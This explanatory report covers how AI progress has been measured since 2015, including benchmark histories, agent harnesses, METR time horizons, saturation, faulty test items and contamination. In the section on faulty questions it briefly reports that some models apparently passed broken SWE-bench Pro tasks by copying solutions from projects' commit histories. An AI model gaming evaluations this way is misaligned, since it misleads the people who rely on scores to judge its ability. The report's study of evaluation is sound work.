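# The Pace of AI Progress Since 2015 and How to Track It on Long, Multi-Step Tasks

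## What it means to track AI progress

Tracking AI progress means measuring what AI systems can do at successive dates and comparing the results. Forecasters need these measurements to judge how soon a capability may arrive, and governments need them to decide which rules are urgent. AI ability has no standard unit, so nearly all the evidence comes from tests, each of which covers a particular kind of task.

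Two early attempts to gather that evidence in one place date from 2017. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, launched its AI Progress Measurement project because, it said, there was no good single place to look up the best results in the field. EFF's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017) was a public notebook that the group stopped updating after that year. Eckersley and Nasser used it to sort the research literature into problems (such as recognising what is in a picture), metrics (a particular test for that problem) and dated measurements (one system's score). They recorded results in vision, language, strategy games and Atari video games. Their entries for ImageNet, a picture-labelling contest, show the best error rate falling from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.3% in 2017.

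The first AI Index, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), drew partly on EFF's data but had a broader scope. It tracked conference attendance and venture investment alongside technical results in areas such as image understanding and theorem proving. Attendance and investment measure how much effort people put into AI, not how much the systems improved. The technical results also needed careful interpretation. The Index listed chess and Go among the games in which computers had reached human level, but Yoav Shoham, who worked on the Index, told Stanford News (2017) that computers still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old.

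### How a test of an agent works

An ImageNet entry records how often a program labeled single pictures correctly. Current systems also attempt tasks with many steps. Testing them on such tasks requires a few more concepts, which one software bug can illustrate. A user of SymPy, a free Python library for algebra, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code tried to use a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this report as a sample problem from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and similar requests that professional developers screened for fairness.

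A *model* is a trained AI system, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It can suggest a repair for kernS, but it cannot open the file or run the program. For that it needs a *harness* (some researchers say "scaffold"), which is software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory, carries out the commands the model writes, and feeds the results back to it. An *agent* is a model running in a loop inside a harness, so it can take many steps towards a goal without help.

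Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how such a run works. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, gives the model the bug report, a copy of the code from before the human repair, a command line and a text editor. The model takes one action, sees the output and takes the next. For the kernS bug, it would probably reproduce the crash, find the function, trace the path on which the variable never gets a value, edit the code and try the input again. The run ends when the model submits its repair or uses up its allowance of *tokens*, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write. Epoch AI also cuts off internet access and deletes the project's later history, because that history contains the human repair and the model could copy it.

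The repair is then graded using the problem's two sets of automated tests, neither of which the agent sees. The first set fails on the broken code and should pass after a correct repair. For kernS, it checks that the function returns the right expression for the input that used to crash it. The second set passes on the broken code and should still pass after the repair, to catch repairs that break something else. The agent gets credit only if both sets pass, so the repair is a *checkable task*, one whose result a program can mark as right or wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

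A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks solved. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, and the best model tested in the paper solved 1.96% of them.

To give such a figure meaning, researchers often add a *human baseline*, which is how well or how fast people do the same tasks. Good baselines are expensive, so researchers often use estimates instead. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the developers who screened the 500 problems judged that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. When METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, had engineers fix four problems from the under-15-minutes group, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four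 problems are far too few to correct the estimates for the whole set, but they are a reason to check whether any baseline was timed or only estimated.

### Score, ability and effect

People who discuss AI progress often confuse three things. A *score* is a number on one particular test. An *ability* is the capacity to do a kind of task, including instances that aren't in any test. An *effect* is what changes in real work when people use the system, such as hours saved or repairs that end up in the product. A rise in the score sometimes comes with a rise in the other two, but not always.

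A score can change even when the model stays the same. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection from the same source, OpenAI found published scores for GPT-4 ranging from 2.7% with a simple early harness to 28.3% with a better one. The harness still affects scores for stronger models. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% in a harness that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Both runs used the same model but different agents, since an agent is a model together with its harness, and users work with the agent. Scores from different years can be soundly compared only if the harness stayed the same or whoever draws the chart accounts for the change.

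A model can also score high on a narrow test without having much general ability. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had overtaken people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. SWE-bench Verified is far closer to real work, but it is also narrow. Brand and Denain point out that 87% of its problems are bug fixes and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. A high score is good evidence that an agent can fix small, clearly described faults in well-known Python code, but weaker evidence that it can design a new system or work on private code that no model saw in training.

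METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows the gap between score and effect. Four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed AI-written repairs, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one, and decided whether they would accept it into their code. On the 95 problems sampled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51 repairs that passed the automated tests, and the later Claude Opus 4 produced 60. The share that the maintainers would also have accepted barely changed. Many of the newer model's repairs passed the tests but failed on code quality, for example by ignoring the project's conventions.

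Across all five models in the study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written repairs that the projects had already adopted). METR does not consider this a fixed limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, although human contributors normally get that chance.

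Acceptance by a reviewer is still only an indirect measure of AI's effect on work. METR measured this effect more directly in early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, at a time when the best models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. Models can also improve without their scores rising once a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models already solve nearly all of it.

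### What makes a task long

Multi-step tasks deserve separate treatment because errors behave differently in them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on the agent keeping track of what it has already found out, doing steps in the order their dependencies require, or noticing and repairing its own mistakes across repeated interactions.

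A task is long in this sense when its steps build on one another, not when there is a lot of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split them up and finish in an hour. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

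Wang and colleagues analyse a run that shows how such a task can go wrong. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was kept, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Turner in the company chat. It sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. No single action was technically hard. The run failed because the agent didn't notice that it had messaged the wrong person, and it continued on the assumption that Turner had received the question.

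The log of that task contains 98 actions and covers 22 minutes, but only two of the actions changed anything outside the agent, and a competent employee would have needed few steps to get the code. The four common measures of task length can give very different results.

**The number of steps** depends on how well the agent works. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long log may indicate a poor agent rather than a demanding task.

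**The number of tokens** depends heavily on the harness. In a simple loop, the model rereads the whole conversation before each new action, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, ten steps involve reading 55,000 tokens and a hundred steps involve about 5 million, over ninety times as many. A run can use many tokens even when the work is easy. Wang and colleagues cite runs of a simulated vending-machine business that exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple.

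**Wall-clock time** varies with the hardware and the company that serves the model, so METR does not publish it for its tests. It also depends on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on games GPT-6 Astra solved in both of ARC Prize's harnesses, the higher-scoring harness used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.66 times faster.

**Human time** is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. It describes the task rather than the agent, so it doesn't change when the model or harness does, which makes it useful for comparisons across years. But it depends on who does the task. METR's figures describe someone new to the project, such as a freelancer in their first week, and a developer who knows the code would often be faster.

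Mixing up these measures causes misunderstandings. METR's best-known figure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a person would take to do tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for five hours. The horizon also does not describe everyday use. Latent Space quotes Anthropic's finding that the median turn in its coding tool, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds when METR's figure was near five hours. The two numbers are compatible because the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs.

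### Doubling times and log scales

Many of the quantities in this field grow *exponentially*, meaning they multiply by the same factor in each equal period of time. The usual measure of their pace is the *doubling time*. A quantity that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* months. In a year, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, while one that doubles every 4 months grows by a factor of 2^3, or 8.

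| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2x | 8x |
| 7 months | 3.3x | 35x |
| 4 months | 8x | 512x |

The seven-month row matches a measured trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Percentage scores cannot keep doubling like this, since a model that solves 60% of a benchmark cannot solve twice as much of it.

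Charts of exponential growth usually have a *logarithmic scale*, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from one minute to two is as long as the step from eight hours to sixteen. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a line that bends upwards means that the doubling time is getting shorter. On an ordinary scale, the same steady growth looks flat for years and then seems to shoot up, so people may see a turning point where there is none. A log scale can also mislead, because an error of a factor of two looks equally small whether it separates one minute from two or one month from two.

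Doubling time can also be calculated from growth. In January 2026, one of the main contributors to the time-horizon paper wrote for METR (2026) that horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months. That is about 2.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months, about half the long-run figure of 6–7 months in the same text. But a calculation from two endpoints is sensitive to errors in either one. If the true growth had been threefold, the doubling time would have been 5.7 months, and if it had been twelvefold, 2.5 months.

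## How fast AI has advanced in different fields since 2015

Few measures of AI progress have a doubling time. Most are percentage scores on individual benchmarks, which start low, rise, and stop being informative once they are high.

### Images, games and proteins

In the ImageNet contest, programs chose from 1,000 labels for each photograph, and an answer counted as correct if any of five guesses was right. In February 2015, Microsoft researchers published a system with an error rate of 4.94%, the first below the usual human estimate of 5.1%. That estimate comes from only one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who practised on 500 images before labelling 1,500 more. A second volunteer with less practice got 12% wrong. The best error rate had fallen to 2.3% when the contest ended in 2017. When allowed a single guess, the best systems reached about 91% accuracy in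 2022.

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players of StarCraft II, a war game in which each player sees only part of the map. Once a program beats the champion, matches against people can't show further progress, but the program may still have weak points. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a program that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games by steering it into positions it evaluated incorrectly. One of the researchers, a good amateur player, then used the same method to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Newer game tests for general models, such as the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3,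 use unfamiliar rules.

Protein structure prediction has the cleanest contest of the three fields. Every two years, the organisers of CASP give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. They score predictions from 0 to 100, and biologists treat about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. For the hardest proteins, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 at CASP14 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 across all targets. Researchers have since turned to how proteins bind to one another, to drugs and to RNA. These problems are scored separately, and at CASP16 in 2024 predictions of RNA shapes still fell well short of AlphaFold 2's results for single proteins.

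### Language and knowledge

GLUE, released in April 2018, was a set of nine language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The best system its makers tried averaged about 70 points. Models passed the human baseline of 87.1 in June 2019. GLUE's harder replacement, SuperGLUE, came out in May 2019 with a best score of 71.5 and a human baseline of 89.8, which models passed in January 2021.

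MMLU, released in September 2020, tests knowledge more than grammar. It has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from international law to physics. Guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. In December 2023, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, using a method that generated 32 answers to each question.

GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 answered about 39% of them correctly when they came out in November 2023. Leading models rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% in autumn 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In September 2026, the score table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the new model at 96.0% and five rival or older models between 92% and 96%.

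With models scoring above 90% on MMLU, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The makers tested candidate questions on leading models and kept the ones the models got wrong. Scores in January 2025 were therefore low by design, which explains part of the later rise.

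The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was about 5% at the start of 2025 and about 25% that autumn, according to Bengio and colleagues. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of many developers' models, reports a score of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. In OpenAI's table, where models had tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 63.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%. It got 78% of the reasoning questions right but only 58% of the knowledge questions. GPT-6 Astra also did better on reasoning (78%) than on knowledge (50%). By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached about 80% overall.

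### Mathematics

When MATH, a set of 12,500 school-competition problems, was published in March 2021, the best score was 6.9%. A version of Google's Gemini tuned for mathematics passed 90% in May 2024 by selecting one answer from 256 attempts at each problem. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in September 2024 without selecting from multiple attempts.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is harder, because each of its six problems needs a full proof. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems together earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took days. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, enough for gold, from models that worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

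FrontierMath measures AI progress in research mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the benchmark's problems as original questions, most of which would take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours and the hardest several days. A program can check each answer. When Tier 4, the hardest group, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems.

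Progress was steady at first. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* (October 2025) reported a score of 10% for Google's model. That month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, or six problems. A second run of GPT-5 Pro also solved six problems, but not the same six, so a difference of one or two problems between models meant little. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro then raised the record from 19% to 31% in January 2026. In March, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

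OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 problems used in those tests. Its models did worse on those 28 than on the rest, so the scores don't support the suspicion that this access gave them an advantage. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it could not, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%.

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. On this version OpenAI lists 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which works out to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Scores rose from 38% to 97.6% in six months partly because of these changes. If all 19 faulty problems had wrong answers on file, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original set. But 38% was still well below 62%, so the models also had to improve substantially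 to reach 97.6%.

Mathematics still has harder problems to test models on. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 questions, chosen by Bloom, of the kind the mathematician Paul Erdős liked to pose. All were unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. That score doesn't mean the same as 3% on MATH, because no human had solved any of these problems. OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, an improvement on the previous best bound of 240.

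### Programming

The top score on SWE-bench was 1.96% when it was released in October 2023. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o in August 2024, and Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because some of its tests reject correct fixes.

New coding tests now replace old ones within months. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists FrontierCode 1.1 among 14 "legacy" tests, along with MATH-500 (a selection from MATH), GPQA Diamond and the original HLE. Its successor, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 private tasks in real open-source projects. An agent's change is graded on whether a maintainer would merge it, and it scores zero if it fails any essential check. Claude Opus 5.5 got the best score, 46%, when Artificial Analysis ran the test in October 2026.

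Recent gains in coding ability differ a lot from test to test. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE v1.1, a software-engineering benchmark, Astra scores 74.1% and Sol scores 72.7%.

### Abstract puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in November 2019 to test reasoning with as little learned knowledge as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most are easy for people. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20%. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 5% without any special software. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power.

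ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, was released in March 2025, when the best models scored below 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra's scores as 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on the 2019 set. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes both sets as tests of "passive" reasoning, in which the solver is given all the information it needs. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to discover the rules by acting.

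### How long benchmarks last

In the table below, a benchmark counts as worn out when a published score passes its human baseline (for the first three tests) or 90% (for most of the others). For SWE-bench Verified and HLE, the date is when a major user dropped the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Launched | Best score at launch | Worn out | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 28.2% error | Feb 2015 | about 54 |
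| GLUE | Apr 2018 | about 70 | Jun 2019 | 14 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | Jan 2021 | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | about 20% (2020 contest) | Dec 2025 | 73 |
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 43.9% | Dec 2023 | 39 |
| MATH | Mar 2021 | 6.9% | May 2024 | 38 |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | Nov 2025 | 24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33.2% | Feb 2026 (OpenAI dropped it) | 18 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | about 5% | Oct 2026 (Artificial Analysis replaced it) | 21 |
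| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | under 5% | by Sep 2026 | at most 18 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 | about 5% | Sep 2026 (corrected set) | 14 |

The six tests from before 2022 lasted a median of just over three years, and the five later ones a median of 18 months. This comparison is biased against the newer tests, because a benchmark launched in January 2025 can't have lasted four years by now, and the table leaves out recent ones that are still hard, such as FrontierMath Erdős. A fairer comparison is how many lasted two years or less, which was two of the six older tests and all five newer ones. The newer tests also mostly started from lower scores, so models improved more in less time. However, eleven tests is a small sample, and these are famous benchmarks that developers work hard to beat.

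A broader sample gives weaker evidence that benchmarks now saturate faster. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. If benchmarks still took as long to saturate as MMLU did, one would expect a much wider gap. The small gap therefore fits the idea of faster saturation, but the study looked at benchmarks at a single point in time and didn't measure how long each took to saturate.

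The study's count of saturated benchmarks also depends on how it treats the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the first and fifth best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio *R*. They then compute an index, exp(−*R*²), which is near 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable, and call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, they compute the uncertainty as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For example, a benchmark with 400 questions on which the top model scores 90% and the fifth 86% is treated as having 20 questions. Its index is about 0.86, so it counts as highly saturated. With all 400 questions counted, the index would be about 0.05. The study sorts benchmarks into five categories of saturation, and only 18.3% stayed in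 the same category when the researchers switched to full question counts, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which kinds of benchmark become saturated than about how many have.

A benchmark's age and number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the study. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items were more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them secret. The study also cites ARC-AGI as a test that had remained unsaturated for years. By September 2026, all five models with an ARC-AGI-1 score in OpenAI's table scored between 97.5% and 98.5%.

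### Where progress has been slower, or is harder to show

Driverless cars are the best-documented example of slow progress. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said in a TED talk that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence four and a half years later. The project, renamed Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of Phoenix, Arizona. By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that, over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

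Self-driving cars improved greatly, but no fixed test measures by how much. The closest measure comes from California, which requires companies to report how often a human test driver has to take over. Google reported 341 such cases over 424,331 miles between September 2014 and November 2015, or one every 1,244 miles. For 2020, Waymo reported one every 29,945 miles, a 24-fold improvement. The next year the figure fell to about one every 8,000 miles, as Waymo did much more of its driving in San Francisco. The drop reflected harder driving conditions rather than worse cars. Because the company chooses where it drives, the reported numbers can't separate changes in the cars' ability from changes in the difficulty of the streets.

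There is even less of a record of progress for household robots. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015, a contest run by the American defence research agency, three of 23 teams completed all eight tasks, which included opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. The winning robot took 44 minutes, with human operators guiding it. Ten years later, the winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 household chores, scored 26%, with credit for partly finished chores. It ran in a computer simulation, which leaves out many of the difficulties of a real kitchen. The two results can't be compared directly because the contests used different tasks and scoring. RoboCup@Home has tested household robots since 2006, but its organisers revise the tasks so often that its scores can't be compared across years either.

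Robots appear to do better in factories, where similar parts keep arriving at a place built for handling them, than in homes, which are all laid out differently. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Language models also do well on a first robotics test from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which measures how well they can understand, plan and act in the physical world. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. The test is a research preview with no earlier scores, and its makers are already adding harder tasks.

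In laboratory science, AI progress is much easier to document on computer tasks than in physical experiments. OpenAI lists scores of 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research workflows carried out at a command line. Bengio and colleagues say that models can troubleshoot virology procedures at expert level. Physical experiments have produced only isolated results. In November 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab hadn't produced any new material. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials.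 The result concerns one process in a laboratory built for automation, so it gives little indication of how an AI system would perform in an ordinary one.

Gains are small on some life-science tests as well as in physical work. GPT-6 Astra raised its predecessor's score from 32.3% to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, from 47.4% to 49.3% on a medicinal chemistry test and from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, though it nearly tripled the score on Terminal-Bench-Science in the same table. OpenAI reported all these figures itself, but a company has little reason to understate its newest model's performance.

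### Why the series have no common rate

These histories show that AI systems have made very large gains on well-specified tasks in many unrelated fields. Leaked answers can't explain all of these gains, because CASP used unpublished protein structures, and on FrontierMath OpenAI's models did at least as well on problems the company had never seen as on those it had.

The series do not show a single rate of progress. Second Thoughts points out that someone who had followed speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores of 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would start improving quickly after 2016. Even for two question-and-answer tests over the same months, which one shows faster progress depends on how improvement is measured. During 2025, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond. The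 gain on Humanity's Last Exam was twice as large in percentage points, but wrong answers fell by 21% there, compared with 40% on GPQA Diamond.

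## Why benchmark scores stop tracking ability

### Saturation

A test can separate two models only while each solves some of its questions and fails others. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally hard questions, and a model's chance of solving one is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *θ*)), where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the questions' difficulty. For a model at 50%, a gain of 0.2 in ability adds about 5 points to the score. At 95% the same gain adds 0.9 points, and at 99% it adds 0.2. The typical error from chance also shrinks as scores rise, but more slowly, from 5 points at 50% to 2.2 at 95% and 1 at 99%. A tester would need about 25 times as many questions to measure ability as precisely at 99% as at 50%. The same problem appears near zero. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which widens the useful range, but scores still change little with ability at either end.

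A model would score 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by guessing. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the ceiling near 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Lee suggests that the differences could be random noise. But sampling error on nearly 16,000 questions is only about a quarter of a point, too small to explain them. Differences in prompts and in how models handle the faulty questions are more likely causes, and neither is good evidence of ability.

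Saturation also depends on which models are compared. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models of very different sizes on 56 benchmarks. It counted a benchmark as saturated if the best model was barely ahead of the median one, and only four qualified. Akhtar and colleagues had compared the best model with the fifth best and found nearly half of their benchmarks highly saturated. A benchmark may still rank small models well when it can no longer separate the best ones.

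### Faulty questions

As scores approach a ceiling, it becomes hard to tell whether the remaining failures come from the models or from flaws in the test. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 Python repairs, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

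The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one implementation. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't specify. One SymPy task describes a single bug in a function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

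The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the practical limit.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers counted 249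 (34.1%). A separate audit of the whole set by one person, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Faults of this kind lower scores, but others raise them. Some SWE-bench Pro tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The agents who reviewed the benchmark named this as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers named it in 9.4%. The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified was very unlikely to find such faults, because it looked only at problems that a model often failed.

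Models seem to have passed many broken tasks. By the agents' count, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6%, but the record is 80.3%. If the model also passed every task with weak tests, its score would still be only 76.7%, or 75.3% by the engineers' count. The best model must therefore also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or unclear instructions. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, remembered them, or copied the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored records of past changes.

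FrontierMath turned out to have an even larger share of faulty problems. From second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI originally estimated that about one in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. The final count, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, was 135 corrected and 12 removed problems across all tiers, or 42% of the original 350. One likely reason the first estimate was so low is that few people could solve these problems, so reviewers had little to check the stored answers against. Once models could solve many of them, a disagreement between a model and the answer key became a useful sign of a possible error. If this explanation is right, the hardest benchmarks will tend to get their most thorough check when they are already close to saturation.

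### Contamination

Contamination means that test problems or their answers were in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its problems and their fixes come from public projects that many AI developers use for training. To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out details that only a model already exposed to the problem would produce. GPT-5 was given the correct fix, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

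All three models reproduced exact details of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, repeated details from the description and the human repair, down to the line numbers. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. A programmer might also know this, but knowing it is different from being able to repair code from a description.

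OpenAI's examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, estimated the effect using small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. They measured the gap between each model's accuracy on the original questions and on reworded versions, then subtracted the gap for an uncontaminated model. Training on the test questions widened the gap by 18.7 percentage points on average, and a single pass through them widened it by 6.2. Models trained only on the benchmark's official practice questions showed no effect.

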